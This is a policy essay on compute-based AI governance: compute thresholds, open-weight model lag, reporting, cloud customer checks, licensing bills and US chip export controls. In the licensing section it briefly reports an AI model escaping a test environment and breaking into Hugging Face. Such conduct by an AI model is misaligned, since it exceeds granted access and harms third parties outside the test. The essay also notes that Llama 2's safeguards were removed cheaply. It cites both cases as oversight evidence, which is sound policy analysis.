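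*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts much of the criticism. Compute is correlated with how well a model predicts text, which is correlated with what the model can do, which is correlated with how dangerous it is. None of these links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected them, the correlation between compute and danger would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and say it should serve only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would then undergo capability tests, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

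Heim and Koessler prefer compute for the first step because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Tests of ability are more informative but come later and cost more. Both sides cite the same research on techniques applied after training. Heim and Koessler read it as showing gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so those gains equal a little over one to two years of growth. Heim and Koessler doubt that smaller models will overtake much larger ones, because developers of the larger models can use the same techniques.

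Their reply works well against false alarms. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the tests clear it and the developer loses some time and money. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about registration, where a mistake usually means some extra paperwork. It adds that thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can test models well.

But a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested, and Hooker is right that such models exist or soon will. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance cannot reliably cover small specialised models like this, and that such models need other rules.

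### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight releases cause a different problem, because people who could never afford to train a frontier model can download one and remove its safeguards. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and $200. The effectiveness of compute oversight therefore depends partly on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

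*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Kimi's score was then 337, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

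*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* is the title of a forecast by Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword. On that date, the best open-source model was still three months behind the frontier. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, which is an example of the performance effect.

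Other measures give different lags. Epoch AI's average of four months is up from three in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public test questions, so the longer figure may be more accurate. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on a different index at its October launch, when the leader had 58. No earlier model with open weights, or about to have them, had come so close to the leader.

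Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro on its Kimi website as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 38 H100s. A small company could rent that many without attracting attention, but serving millions of people would take a large data centre. Regulators could therefore find the biggest users of an open-weight model, but probably not a small group running one copy to commit a crime.

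### What a regulator could do in a few months

Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute policy may have more effect on when and to whom dangerous capabilities spread than on whether they spread. If a closed model is good at finding flaws in software, a regulator with three months before that capability spreads could have the model tested thoroughly, warn the companies whose products are at risk and help them use it to find and repair the flaws. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend this sort of information-sharing between governments and the largest developers.

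Repairs must also reach users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Three months is rarely enough to pass a law or develop a vaccine. In biology, even a better model may not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design.

Compute oversight can give regulators earlier warning. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately before they release anything. A regulator that knows about a large training run can ask to test the model before its release. If a laboratory finishes a model two months before releasing it, and an open-weight competitor follows three months after the release, the regulator has five months to prepare instead of three.

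The developers of the best open-weight models also need large clusters, so the same methods could apply to them before they release a model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before publishing the parameters, which left at least that long for outside tests. An American regulator could require such tests of Amazon but not of Moonshot. If the United States had barred all its companies from publishing open-weight models, the lag on 3 December would still have been 93 days.

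## Setting up reporting, customer checks and licensing

A government that wants to test powerful models before release needs a rule for deciding which models to test. Most existing rules start from an estimate of how much computation a developer will use in training.

### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are used to multiply the parameter by some number and add the result to a running total, and about four more to work backwards through the model and find how the parameter should change.

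Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of text:

C = 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 can in theory carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but a more realistic figure is 4 × 10¹⁴ because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips. At that rate, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the run in 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. This uses 83 million chip-hours, which cost about $167 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, not counting staff and failed experiments.

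Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N in the formula counts only the parameters in use. A model with 3 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion for each token would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train on the same text. That is a fifth of the total above, although the model is six times as large. The formula also leaves out any training after the main run, so lawmakers have to decide whether to count it.

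### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Training compute | Further test | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but officials can add or exempt models | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ | Revenue and spending for the heavier duties | Bill, since revised |
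| Draft bill circulated by Anthropic | 10²⁵ | $500 million revenue test | Draft, under revision |

The model in the example exceeds every compute threshold in the table. If it were trained on half as much text, it would use 6 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed only the two lower thresholds.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model's parameters, and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The lower threshold was meant to cover small specialised models, but AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below it too. Owners of clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. The 50,000 chips in the example reach half that rate in 16-bit arithmetic, so their owner might not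 have had to report them, even though the developer would have had to report the model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent reporting rule.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the parameters and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to warrant these duties, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. This flexibility partly answers Sara Hooker's complaint that compute is a poor guide to risk.

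Incident reporting has been less successful. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes two incidents from 2026. The one in May involved RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and the one in June was a breach of a health portal belonging to the Australian government. OpenAI did not report the May incident and has not said whether it reported the one in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. A threshold only identifies which companies a regulator should watch, and a company that interprets its duties narrowly can comply with the law and still leave the regulator uninformed.

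Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state doesn't set a standard for the framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several states moved away from liability and towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

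### Reporting duties that rise with size

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would build a national system on the same 10²⁶ line. It counts later "substantial modification" of a model as well as the original training. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
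|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Give a licensed outside assessor continuing access |

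Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, puts about five companies in the top tier. The lowest tier has no revenue test. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the earlier discussion draft from June would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million.

The higher tiers would miss a laboratory with $10 billion from investors and no product to sell. It would have almost no revenue, so it would stay in the lowest tier however large its training runs. California's revenue test has the same flaw. Lawmakers presumably chose revenue to protect small firms, but a threshold based on compute spending would protect them nearly as well, since no small firm can afford a billion dollars' worth of compute.

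Trahan published a revised version in November. It makes federal law a minimum that states may exceed, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised version also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that trains its own more capable successor.

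### Checking customers in the cloud

All these duties depend on developers reporting their own activities. Cloud companies can provide a second source of information, because they know who rented their chips, how many and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies protect models and data centres from theft, keep records that a regulator can use, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. The starting point is a know-your-customer check, an idea borrowed from banking, which would require cloud companies to identify large customers and report certain uses.

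The provider can start the check with its billing records. An H100 running at its full theoretical speed would need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a customer who has bought fewer cannot have reached that threshold on that provider's machines. The developer in the example buys 83 million chip-hours, and the provider can flag that account without seeing the customer's code or data.

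Many flagged customers will be harmless. A company that runs a chatbot on 10,000 chips passes 28 million chip-hours in under four months without training anything. The provider can often distinguish training from running a finished model because chips in a training run exchange results constantly, while copies of a finished model work mostly independently. Heim, Fist and colleagues think providers could make this broad distinction using information they already collect, but say the methods need more research, particularly on detecting customers who try to disguise their work.

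A customer could also spread the 83 million chip-hours over four providers, leaving each with about 21 million and no reason to report the customer. Splitting one large training run this way is technically hard, but it may not be if the machines are in neighbouring buildings and only the billing is split. The regulator would therefore have to combine the providers' records and identify each customer's real owner, as banks must do with shell companies.

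Customer checks don't work when a developer trains on its own machines. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, so no outside cloud provider can report it. Meta rents some of its computing power, but it also owns enough chips to train a frontier model without renting. For such runs, regulators must rely on the companies' own reports and on inspections. Heim, Fist and colleagues' scheme works best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of the computing power they use. Separating cloud businesses from AI laboratories would extend the scheme to Google.

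Anti-monopoly writers still have a reason to be wary of customer checks. Cloud companies already see sensitive information about developers that compete with them, and a legal duty to study customers' work would give them an excuse to learn more. A rule could limit the harm by letting cloud companies collect only customers' identities, chip-hours and coarse measures of network traffic, and by barring staff who see this data from sharing it with the company's own AI lab.

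American lawmakers have come close to requiring such checks several times. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when he left office. SB 1047 would have made operators of large clusters identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model, ask what it was for, and be able to shut the work down. SB 53 dropped these requirements. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, would have put frontier models, advanced chips and cloud infrastructure under one new office, but Congress didn't pass it. The main federal bills of late 2026 put most of their duties on developers. That seems a mistake, because reports from dishonest developers are the least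 reliable.

### Approval, or a power to stop

Reporting lets officials see what is happening. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills before Congress, which differ mainly in whether officials could also prevent what they see. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

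| Bill | Who tests the model | Government's control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Can block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Must approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Sets safety standards; can block release |

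A licence and a power to stop differ in what happens when officials do nothing. MONITOR blocks a model's release until someone approves it, while FRONTIER allows release unless someone objects. An overworked or timid regulator would therefore hold up harmless models under MONITOR and let dangerous ones through under FRONTIER. In FRONTIER's July text, an outside assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The Secretary had to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Defying the order could cost $10 million a day.

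The United States already has something like a licensing system for frontier AI models, though no statute establishes one. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that a 2026 executive order asked some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. The reviews are officially voluntary. But the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, promoting a bill to require a shutdown switch, says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models whose hacking abilities alarmed it. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. A developer might well prefer even a strict published standard, with a right of appeal, over an official's discretion.

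Approval before release comes too late for some dangers. Lieu's office cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A licence to sell that model would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during testing. SAFE goes furthest on this point. It would have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before it sells them. It would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, make companies keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the input that officials can count most easily, so such a limit would probably take the form of a cap on operations or chips. A report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed in November that the state should have similar powers to cap self-improvement and order emergency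 shutdowns. (Whether developers could agree on limits among themselves is a separate question of competition law.)

A government could go further and require approval before training begins. Because nobody can forecast a model's skills well before it is trained, officials could assess little besides the size of the run, the developer's plans for testing and its protection against theft. With that information, they could apply a condition such as "no run above 10²⁷ operations without proper security", but they could not conclude that the finished model will be safe.

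Any approval system also needs enough examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that mandatory evaluation before release is only as effective as the testing agency's capacity allows. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Suppose that each laboratory releases six models a year and each review takes 30 days. The agency would have two or three reviews under way at any time with five laboratories, and about 25 with fifty. Licensing depends on concentration among developers more than any other part of the regime does, and competition policy aims to reduce that concentration.

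None of the three bills is law. SAFE is the only one with a sponsor from each party, but it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Two older efforts are also pending. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (Biometric Update) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers above a compute threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. In September the two senators were pressing for a vote. That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that other Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a duty of care, a power to block models and a clause overriding state laws.

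### Whether licensing protects the incumbents

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot foresee everything people will do with it and so cannot guarantee that it is safe. A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would in practice stop developers from releasing full models to the public. Governments and the largest companies would still have them, while everyone else would get only the restricted products those companies chose to sell. If AI is as powerful as the supporters of licensing believe, he argues, that gap in access is a grave danger. Howard would instead regulate harmful uses and let many people study the models, including those who build defences.

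The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare licensing to nuclear non-proliferation, which works only as long as nobody obtains the forbidden technology. Knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and costs keep falling, so they expect restrictions on access to fail eventually. Meanwhile, the restrictions leave society dependent on a few companies and models, so a flaw in one could do damage everywhere at once. They prefer resilience, which means many separate defences that limit harm whoever has the technology. For instance, software companies can fix flaws faster, and firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders. They also favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so they object to licensing but not to most of what SB 53 requires.

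The AI Now Institute worries more about who writes the rules. It has complained that AI companies helped set the voluntary safety standards. That complaint applies more strongly to a licence, because whoever defines "safe" can define it as whatever the leading companies already do. The institute doesn't oppose requiring approval, however, and in 2023 it joined two other groups in proposing that companies should have to prove that their systems are not harmful, both before and after release. An independent regulator with the power to demand such proof would be stricter than most safety researchers have asked for.

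Supporters of licensing reply that the thresholds are too high to affect newcomers, that laws exempt smaller firms from the heavier duties, and that compliance costs little compared with training. The estimates for reporting support the claim about cost. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in 2024, it expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, which at $300 an hour comes to $100,000, or 0.06 per cent of the $167 million training run in the example. No company would abandon a frontier model over that amount, although an agency proposing a rule has a strong incentive to keep its estimate low.

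Audits and outside assessors cost more, and there are no good figures for them. Suppose a full compliance programme costs $20 million a year. A developer at the bottom of FRONTIER's large tier spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so the programme would take 6 per cent of that budget. At the bottom of the very large tier, it would take 0.6 per cent. Fixed costs do favour big companies, as Howard and the others say, but 6 per cent would hardly shut a smaller developer out. FRONTIER also reserves continuing assessment for the very large tier.

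Waiting for approval could cost far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra $3 billion a year, a 30-day review postpones about $250 million of sales, which is more than the final training run cost. A company that already has a successful model can keep selling it during the review, but a newcomer whose only product is under review has nothing to sell and must still pay its engineers and its cloud bill. The objection that regulation entrenches established companies is therefore much stronger against licensing than against reporting, and it gets stronger as reviews get longer. It would help to set a legal deadline after which the developer could release the model if officials had not objected. But that would turn the licence back into a power to stop releases, and a slow regulator would let dangerous models through.

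Companies' lobbying gives some evidence on whether they see licensing as protection. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, as CSIS recalls, which is what Howard's argument would predict. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that pointed the other way. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reported that it uses the lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ but leaves it to courts to halt a model, for 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and said it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic promised a revision after safety advocates protested, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. One draft from one company is limited evidence, but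 it suggests that capture may now take the form of a weak law that the leading companies can accept, rather than the strict law that critics in 2023 expected to keep others out.

A high threshold also becomes cheaper to reach over time. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the same run costs $70 million after two years and $35 million after four, and the rule starts to cover companies it wasn't meant for. FRONTIER would let officials raise its thresholds to keep up, but the July text gave them no power to lower one. This helps newcomers but is a problem for safety, because better algorithms are making dangerous models possible with less computation.

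Open-weight developers have the best argument that licensing would shut them out, and neither high thresholds nor exemptions would solve the problem. The strongest open-weight models come from expensive training runs, so they will usually exceed the threshold. Their developers cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a careful regulator would demand more proof of safety from them than from a company that can switch off its service. American developers would have to meet that standard, but the Chinese developer Moonshot would not, at least for models that people download from abroad. A strict American licence might therefore leave American users choosing between a few closed services and open-weight models from China.

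## Learning from export controls on AI chips

An American licensing law cannot bind Moonshot, but the American government can influence how many chips Chinese developers get. Since 2022 it has tried to limit that number with export controls, which require companies to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad. No government has used compute as a lever on a larger scale, so these controls are the best available evidence of how such a lever works in practice.

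The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In August 2022 it told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell their best AI chips to China. General rules followed on 7 October and also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology. This includes practically everything from TSMC, so BIS could stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer without asking Taiwan. The United States needed its allies' help to control chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands and Japan brought in their own restrictions only in 2023.

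### Designing chips to fit the rules

BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

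In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added lower limits for chips with a lot of computing power for their area. One of these limits started at a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

| Chip | Score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
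| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 does arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster, and memory speed often matters more for running a finished model (inference). The rule therefore restricted training much more than inference. Chipmakers can design around any published threshold, and BIS took a year to close the gap that had allowed exports of the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By the formula C = 6ND, that run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than the threshold in any of the AI laws now in force.

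### Caps for most of the world

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, his administration published a "diffusion framework" that extended the controls to most countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, stayed barred. About 120 others faced caps. By default, each could import chips with a total score of 790 million through the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. That is a quarter of the number of chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025. The framework also restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

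The framework was the closest any government has come to what Sastry and colleagues call allocation, but it never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. It negotiated with individual countries instead. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

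### Permits for sale

The policy on China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July it let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a trade deal over the rare-earth magnets China had been withholding. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent.

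The payments are legally awkward, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging for a licence. For the H200, the administration used an import tariff, collected when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The payments also undermine the reason for having a control. If a chip would help the Chinese army, it would help just as much after Nvidia pays a quarter of the price to the government. The administration separately argues for selling older chips because Chinese developers who build on American hardware are less likely to switch to Huawei's. That may be right, but the argument doesn't depend on Nvidia paying.

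In January 2026 a new rule required BIS to review H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The results became public on 19 November, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The US Defense Department lists all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

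Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 implies that Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and AMD's comparable chip counts as slightly more. The approved chips would have nearly doubled China's stock if they had all arrived, but they did not. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them, even though it still had approvals.

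### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Grunewald and Fist, whose work Epoch AI uses, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, interviewed people who knew of the deals, and concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At an assumed $35,000 a chip, that is about 29,000 chips, or 115,000 a year at that rate. This is fairly close to Grunewald and Fist's central estimate, although the newspaper's figure is a minimum and covers a later period.

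Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, though he maintained that the company had obeyed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 4,600 chips at the same assumed price. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

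BIS approvals by May 2026 covered more than six times the central estimate of a year's smuggling. Better enforcement would still matter, because smugglers can sell chips and reach customers that no official would approve. But licensing decisions potentially affected China's compute much more than smuggling did.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, which was legal because the chips never entered China. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers doing so in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The House has passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access.

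The administration acted before the Senate did, issuing a rule in mid-November 2026. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia to identify who is using their chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements. The identification requirement is a know-your-customer check like the one Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed, but it is meant to block China's access, not to find dangerous training runs.

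### What happened to Chinese AI

Export controls have most clearly affected how much AI compute China has. Chinese companies own roughly 5% of the world's total, although China has the second-largest economy and some of the best AI engineers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

Differences in spending also explain some of the gap in compute between China and the US. In February 2025 Alibaba announced plans to spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI over three years, while Amazon's capital budget for 2026 alone is about four times as large. The controls may have caused part of that difference, since a company that cannot buy good chips has less reason to budget for them. Nobody can observe what Alibaba would have spent without the controls, so any estimate of their effect on China's compute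 is partly a guess.

The effect on models is harder to see. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed model when Moonshot released its parameters. That gap could be read as evidence that the controls failed, but a follower needs less compute than a leader, and Chinese developers had H800s, H20s and rented chips. A chip shortage may limit how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve more than it lowers the test scores of its best model. The evidence suggests that the controls reduced the scale of Chinese AI without leaving its best models far behind.

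The controls have also given Chinese chip makers customers. Companies that might have bought from Nvidia now have a reason to help Huawei improve its hardware and software, and in 2024 the Chinese government set up a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). It had started the first in 2014, so the controls sped up an existing policy. Huawei's share of world shipments was still tiny at the end of 2025, even with the help of foreign-made chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of its AI processors from TSMC through another company. Denying China chips creates demand for Huawei's products, while denying it ASML's best machines limits how many Huawei can make. Relaxing the second restriction while keeping the first would therefore help China's chip industry.

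### Dependence on Nvidia

The Megaspeed case shows how much the government relied on the company it was regulating. Megaspeed is a Singapore firm that bought Nvidia chips and rents computing power to Chinese companies, and American investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing. According to the government's account in Tang's report, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the next month. Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let visiting Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

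So Nvidia could stop selling to a customer while the government was still gathering records. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump is right, the delay had a diplomatic motive and was unrelated to the difficulty of tracing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November rule on remote access, but Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms by the end of November.

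The politics of these exports will be familiar to anti-monopoly writers. Huang confirmed to senators that Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the affair a "huge corruption scandal". The timing alone doesn't prove that the gift influenced the decision, and the White House denies that Trump's Nvidia shares create a conflict of interest. But revenue-sharing creates a conflict even without corruption, because it gives the government a financial reason to keep granting permits. If all 879,868 approved chips had sold at an assumed $30,000 each, the government's 25% share would have been $6.6 billion, more than thirty times BIS's 2024 budget.

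Breaking up Nvidia would probably not weaken the controls much, since two American successors would have to obey the same rule. BIS would have sent three letters in August 2022 instead of two. With more suppliers, officials would have more sales records to check, but the controls would depend less on any one company's choices or lobbying. Safety researchers who value concentration because it makes control easier should count that dependence as a drawback.

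### Taking the decision away from the president

Congress is now trying to put the controls into law. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing attacked the plan for this and two other measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Reuters reported that lawmakers thought the measures were more likely to pass after the Megaspeed revelations (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott endorsed them for the first time on 3 December (Politico, quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

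*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three measures whose sponsors needed one last approval before adding them to the final text. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. The Chip Security Act would have officials track where exported chips go.

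None of this was law as of 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in one has a good chance of becoming law, but last-minute deals can still remove it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar measure removed. Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

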